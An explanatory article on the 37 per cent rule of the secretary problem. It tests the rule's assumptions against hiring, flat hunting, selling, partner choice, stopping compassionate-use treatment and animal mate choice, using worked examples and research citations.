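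In 2026, researchers tested 2,520 people on this problem. The participants did well, probably in part because they could repeat earlier choices, which removes most of the penalty for searching too long. Diners also learn how good a dish is as soon as they try it, while a secretary-problem searcher gets only one, often misleading, result per search. Standards that change at a constant rate may also help. Baumann and colleagues note that other researchers have found such standards in tasks like this one, where people choose between trying something new and returning to what they know.

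## Where has the rule been applied, and does it fit?

Outside mathematics, the 37 per cent rule mostly appears as advice on hiring, house hunting and dating. Scientific American's *This Elegant Math Problem Helps You Find the Best Choice* recommends it for such searches if the searcher knows the number of options, sees them one at a time in any order, wants only the best and can't go back to an earlier one. Few real searches meet all these conditions.

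### Hiring

An employer usually has one post to fill and, after the closing date, knows how many people have applied. But the employer can interview a shortlist, compare the candidates and make an offer to the best, so there is no stopping problem. The secretary problem is relevant only when good applicants become unavailable soon after their interviews.

When applicants may take other jobs, the employer rarely knows how many are left. In Hill's example in American Scientist, an employer knows how many salespeople could apply, but not how many have already taken other jobs. Hill and Krengel's randomized rules cover this case. With at most five applicants, the rules guarantee about a 35 per cent chance of hiring the best.

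Employers also see more than ranks, since they have test scores and remember earlier applicants. This knowledge makes refusals matter less. In *Optimal Choice of the Best Available Applicant in the Full-information Models*, Tamaki studied an employer who sees each applicant's value, knows the distribution the values come from, and wants the best applicant who would accept. As the number of applicants grows, the chance of success approaches 58 per cent whatever the refusal rate.

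But interviewers make mistakes. Ramsey (2024) describes a model by Skarupski in which an applicant may look better than they are, but never worse. The employer should still reject a first batch and then take the first applicant who looks better than everyone before. Because some applicants who look like the best so far are not, the first batch should generally be larger, and the chance of success is lower.

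The rule's assumption that applicants arrive in random order could also easily fail. If applicants learned that an employer always rejects the first third, nobody who wanted the job would accept an early interview.

The classic rule fits hiring worst in its aim, which is to maximise the chance of getting the very best applicant, because the second-best is usually worth hiring too. *Optimal Choice*, a tutorial with computer code, simulated 100,000 searches among ten options. Lindley's rule, which loosens its standards as the search goes on and aims for the best average rank, still picked the best option 33 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the classic rule. Lindley's rule suits an employer with no experience of filling the post, while one who has filled it many times can set a pass mark and lower it as the applicants run out.

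### Flat hunting

David Wees, who designs mathematics curricula, used the rule to find a flat. In a seller's market he had to commit at the viewing or lose the place, so he couldn't go back to one he had turned down. He estimated he could see 26 flats before his six-month deadline, rejected the first ten and signed for the next one he preferred to all of them. The best cutoff for 26 options is nine, but rejecting a tenth lowered his chance of getting the best flat by only 0.05 percentage points.

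The number of flats was an estimate, and the order was probably close to random. The other two assumptions fit badly, because a flat hunter can learn a lot about the market from online listings, and the second-best flat is still a good place to live.

To see how much this matters, suppose the hunter scores each flat out of 100, taking the rent into account, and that scores are spread evenly. The hunter must take the 26th flat after rejecting the rest, and each viewing is as much of a nuisance as losing one point of score. There are three ways to search:

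- The 37 per cent rule rejects nine flats and then takes the next record.
- The shorter look follows Bearden, whose square-root formula gives a cutoff of four.
- The reservation value is the score at which one more viewing gains one point on average, which is about 86. The hunter takes the first flat that reaches it.

| Rule | Chance of the best flat | Average score | Average viewings | Score minus cost of viewings |
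|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject 9, then leap | 38.0% | 77.7 | 18.9 | 58.8 |
| Reject 4, then leap | 30.5% | 82.3 | 11.9 | 70.4 |
| Take the first flat scoring 86 | 34.8% | 92.0 | 7.0 | 85.0 |

The reservation value gives a much better flat with less than half the viewings, and finds the best one almost as often as the 37 per cent rule. The main reason is that a hunter who follows the 37 per cent rule and rejects the first nine flats ends up with the last one by default 35 per cent of the time. With the reservation value, the hunter runs out of flats about 2 per cent of the time.

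But choosing a good reservation value requires knowing the market. If every flat is ten points worse than the hunter believes, a threshold of 86 gives an average score of 70.7 after about 16 viewings, while the shorter look gives 72.3 after 12. The 37 per cent rule still does worst, at 67.7. Someone new to a city would therefore benefit from viewing a few flats before setting a threshold.

*Algorithms to Live By*, a popular book by Brian Christian quoted in Big Think, recommends spending the first eleven days of a month's search only looking. The book's stated aim is to maximise the chance of finding the best flat, and the advice is sound for that aim. In the example, though, the 37 per cent rule raises that chance by three percentage points compared with using the reservation value, and lowers the average score by 14 points.

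### Selling a house or another asset

Selling a house clearly matches the classic problem only in that the seller makes a single sale. Offers come in money, so sellers have no reason to rely on ranks alone. They usually don't know how many offers will come, and an offer slightly below the best is worth nearly as much. Buyers may also leave their offers open for a while.

A reservation value suits this search better. Suppose recent sales suggest offers spread evenly between £280,000 and £320,000, and waiting for another offer costs £1,000 in upkeep and delay. The seller should accept the first offer above about £311,000, which takes four or five offers on average. A seller with a deadline should lower this figure as it approaches. The seller of an unusual house knows less about likely offers, but a few past sales of similar houses can replace part of the looking phase.

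Share and commodity prices don't come in random order, because tomorrow's price starts from today's. If a price is always equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount, no rule for selling by a fixed date gets more than today's price on average. A seller or buyer who knows something about how prices move can use backward induction to decide when to trade.

In Hill's example, a company must buy its energy on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. Monday's price is 100, and Tuesday's is equally likely to be 110 or 90. If Tuesday's price is 110, Wednesday's averages 105, so the company should wait. If Tuesday's price is 90, Wednesday's averages 92.5, so the company should buy on Tuesday. Waiting on Monday therefore costs 97.5 on average, which is better than buying at 100.

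Under the look-then-leap rule, the company would reject Monday's price and then take the first lower one, which happens to give the same decisions here. But if a price of 90 on Tuesday usually led to about 80 on Wednesday, the company should wait, while under the rule it would still buy at 90.

### Choosing a partner

Michael Trick, now dean of Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar, applied the rule to his love life in his twenties. He assumed that he would date from 18 to 40 and meet potential partners at a steady rate. The first 37 per cent of that period ended at 26, when he resolved to propose to the next woman he liked more than everyone he had dated before. He proposed to a woman who met that standard, and she turned him down.

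Nobody knows how many partners they will meet, so the advice to look until a certain age relies on Bruss's 1/e-law, which uses time instead of the number of options. The law assumes that people arrive independently, at times that follow a known pattern, and that better partners are no more likely than others to come early or late. It also requires a fixed end to the search.

The age of 26 depends on meeting potential partners at a steady rate. If someone instead meets half of them between 18 and 22, perhaps at university, and the rest evenly up to 40, the looking phase should end just before 21. Waiting until 26 would mean passing over about 61 per cent of potential partners, and the chance of ending with the best would fall from about 37 to 30 per cent.

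The other assumptions are harder to fix. People in a relationship meet fewer alternatives, so whom they meet depends on their earlier choices. Some of the most desirable partners may marry early, which would make waiting riskier than the rule implies. Comparing two people properly can take months or years, but the model assumes that the searcher ranks each person as soon as they meet.

Changing the aim or allowing for refusals also lowers the age. If potential partners arrive at a steady rate from age 18 to 40 and each proposal has an even chance of success, Trick should have started proposing at about 23 and a half. Someone who wants a low average rank should accept the best so far from about 23 years and 8 months, the second best so far from about 28, and the third best from about 30. These figures depend on the assumption of steady arrivals, which the simulated rule of looking at a dozen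 partners first does not need.

### Stopping an untested treatment

In compassionate use, doctors give seriously ill patients an unapproved drug, or an approved one at an unapproved dose, because no other treatment is left. If several patients are waiting, the doctor must decide how long to continue treating them. Bruss (2018), in *A Mathematical Approach to Comply with Ethical Constraints in Compassionate Use Treatments*, proposed that the doctor try to stop on the last success. Everyone the drug could help would then have received it, and no later patient would suffer its side effects without benefit.

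This problem involves no ranking, and the odds theorem needs only independent events with known probabilities. Patients' reactions to a drug are plausibly independent. Bruss starts with the unrealistic case in which the doctor knows each patient's chance of success. His example has seven patients whose chances are 35, 10, 5, 30, 10, 15 and 25 per cent. When the odds of success are added from the last patient backwards, the total passes 1 at the fourth patient. The doctor should therefore treat the first three whatever happens, then stop after the next success.

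This stops on the last success 42 per cent of the time. Swapping the first and fourth patients in the order raises the figure to 43 per cent.

In practice the doctor doesn't know the chances, so Bruss suggests estimating them along the way:

1. Give each patient a health score between 0 and 1. The patient's chance of success is this score times p, the drug's unknown underlying success rate.
2. After each treatment, estimate p by dividing the number of successes so far by the total health score of the patients treated.
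3. Use this estimate to work out the odds of success for each patient still waiting, and add them up.
4. Stop when the total is below 1.

Suppose ten patients are equally ill, and the drug helps only the second and fifth of the first eight. After seven treatments, the estimated odds of success for each remaining patient are 2/5, which add up to 1.2 for three patients, so the doctor continues. After the eighth, the odds fall to 2/6, which add up to 0.67 for two patients, so the doctor stops. If the chances were known, the doctor would stop only after a success, but here a failure can end the series because it lowers the estimated odds.

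The method doesn't work if the series begins with failures, because the estimate is then zero and the formula recommends stopping after the first patient. Bruss leaves this decision to the doctor and patients, who should know how many failures there have been. Once the drug has helped someone, the doctor can also tell those waiting how likely further successes are. In the example, the estimated chance that neither of the last two patients would benefit is 56 per cent.

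Bruss also considers a doctor who doesn't know how many patients will come, and suggests refusing new requests once the expected number of further successes falls to one. He does not claim that any of the rules for unknown success rates is optimal. They approach the optimum as the number of patients grows, and he reports good results in simulations, but compassionate use often involves very few patients. *Links between Brownian processes, proportional increments and the last hitting times* (2019) describes the general problem of partly known success rates as open. If the doctor has no information at all, predicting future successes from the rate so far gives a solution.

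The most serious ethical objection is that the doctor may turn away someone whom the drug would have helped. In the example with seven patients, this happens 18 per cent of the time. Bruss replies that the chance of any further success shrinks with each treatment, so sparing the remaining patients the side effects becomes the priority. Those patients are also free to look for alternatives.

That reply doesn't fully answer the objection. If the fourth patient recovers, the doctor turns away the seventh, who has a 25 per cent chance, despite having treated the second and third, whose chances were 10 and 5 per cent. When the chances are known and independent, the fourth patient's recovery doesn't change the seventh's chance. Bruss starts from the medical principle that the expected benefit should outweigh the risk for each patient, and on that principle the seventh has a stronger claim to treatment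 than the second or third. The objection is weaker when the success rate is unknown, because a recovery raises the doctor's estimate of it and encourages the doctor to continue.

Another objection is that the health scores are guesswork. Bruss suggests that the doctor could rank the patients by health and space the scores evenly between a lowest and a highest value. He also proposes agreeing with the patients beforehand on the lowest chance of success worth accepting, though he notes that patients in this position often accept great risks. As of 2018, he knew of no interest in the method among doctors.

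### How animals choose mates

Animals searching for a mate face a similar problem, and biologists have mostly tested two models of it. Wiegmann, Angeloni and colleagues (2013), in *Mate choice decisions by searchers*, trace both to economics through a 1980 paper by Janetos. In one, a female inspects a fixed number of males and mates with the best. In the other, she accepts the first male above a fixed threshold, as the worker in McCall's model accepts the first wage that is high enough. Both differ from the look-then-leap rule, because the first requires her to be able to return to a male she inspected earlier and the second requires her to have a standard before she starts.

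Females typically inspect only a few males before choosing a mate. Roff and Fairbairn (2014), in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, collected counts for 20 species and found that females inspected 4.5 males on average, with a median of 2.9. Species averages ranged from 1.3 in a poison-dart frog to 17 in Lawe's parotia, a bird of paradise. With three options, the rule's looking phase would be one male. Some females don't compare males at all, and *Only distance matters* describes a population of poison frogs whose females are not choosy.

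Laboratory work on a field cricket supports a threshold that can fall. Beckers and Wagner (2011), in *Mate sampling strategy in a field cricket*, played females recorded songs with different chirp rates. The females preferred rates above 3 chirps a second to rates below it, but did not discriminate among the rates above 3 or among those below it. Twenty minutes after a fast song, they responded much less to a slow one. After 24 hours, they responded about equally to both, which suggests they lower the threshold when they have not heard an attractive male recently.

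Green swordtail fish seem to adjust their standard as they go. In *Comparative evaluation over time during mate choice in the green swordtail*, Bullough, Kuijper and Kelley (2025) showed 30 females animations of males in six sizes, one at a time. The time a female spent near a male depended on both that male and the one before. The females preferred larger males, but less strongly than when they saw two at once. Bullough and colleagues could not explain the pattern with any simple comparison of sizes.

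Field observations rarely settle which rule a female uses. *Lekking as collective behaviour* points out that on a lek, a shared display ground, a female choosing the best of several males should return to one she visited earlier, while a female with a threshold should not. But as Wiegmann and colleagues explain, a female with a threshold may run out of time and go back to the best male she has seen. They recommend looking at the first encounter instead. A female who samples a fixed number of males should be equally likely to reject the first one whatever his quality, while a female with a threshold should be more likely to accept him if he is good. A look-then-leap searcher would also always reject the first male, so this test could not distinguish that rule from sampling a fixed number.

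Females become less choosy when searching for a mate takes more effort or is more dangerous, as the theory of reservation values predicts. Female sticklebacks that have to swim against a current become more receptive to less attractive males, and female crickets are more likely to choose a less attractive call when a predator threatens them near the attractive one.

If females know the distribution of male quality, a threshold never does worse than a fixed sample. But in simulations by Luttbeg, cited by Wiegmann and colleagues, a fixed sample could do better when females misjudged the average male. A female whose threshold is too low or too high accepts or rejects too many males, whereas comparing a few males works equally well if all of them are better or worse than she expected. *Males of a sexually cannibalistic spider chemically assess relative female quality* notes the same weakness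 of fixed standards where mate quality varies over space or time, but adds that a threshold requires no memory and so may suit animals with small brains.

### A puzzle or advice?

Every use so far breaks several of the six assumptions. *Optimal Choice* asks whether mathematical advice for real life is an oxymoron, and answers that the rule is practical advice for decisions that meet its assumptions. That is true, but few searches meet them.

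Samuels offers a broader defence. A searcher who knows more than the ranks can always ignore the extra knowledge, and so can do at least as well as someone using ranks alone. Ranks alone can also do surprisingly well. If 1,000 options have values spread evenly over a range whose ends the searcher doesn't know, a searcher using only ranks can expect to end within about 0.4 per cent of the top of the range. The best use of the values improves this only to about 0.35 per cent.

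A learned baseline works well even for a searcher with almost no memory. In a rule Samuels and Rubin studied, the searcher remembers only one option at a time. They look for a while, then accept the first option that beats the best one from that period. If none does, they forget that best option and start a new looking period. Under the best rule of this kind, the chosen option's average rank is no worse than about 7.4, however long the search.

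The rule's minimum chance of success is guaranteed only if the options arrive in random order. A flat hunter who knows nothing about the market can rely on it if good flats are as likely to appear early as late, but a trader watching a price cannot, because prices do not arrive in random order.
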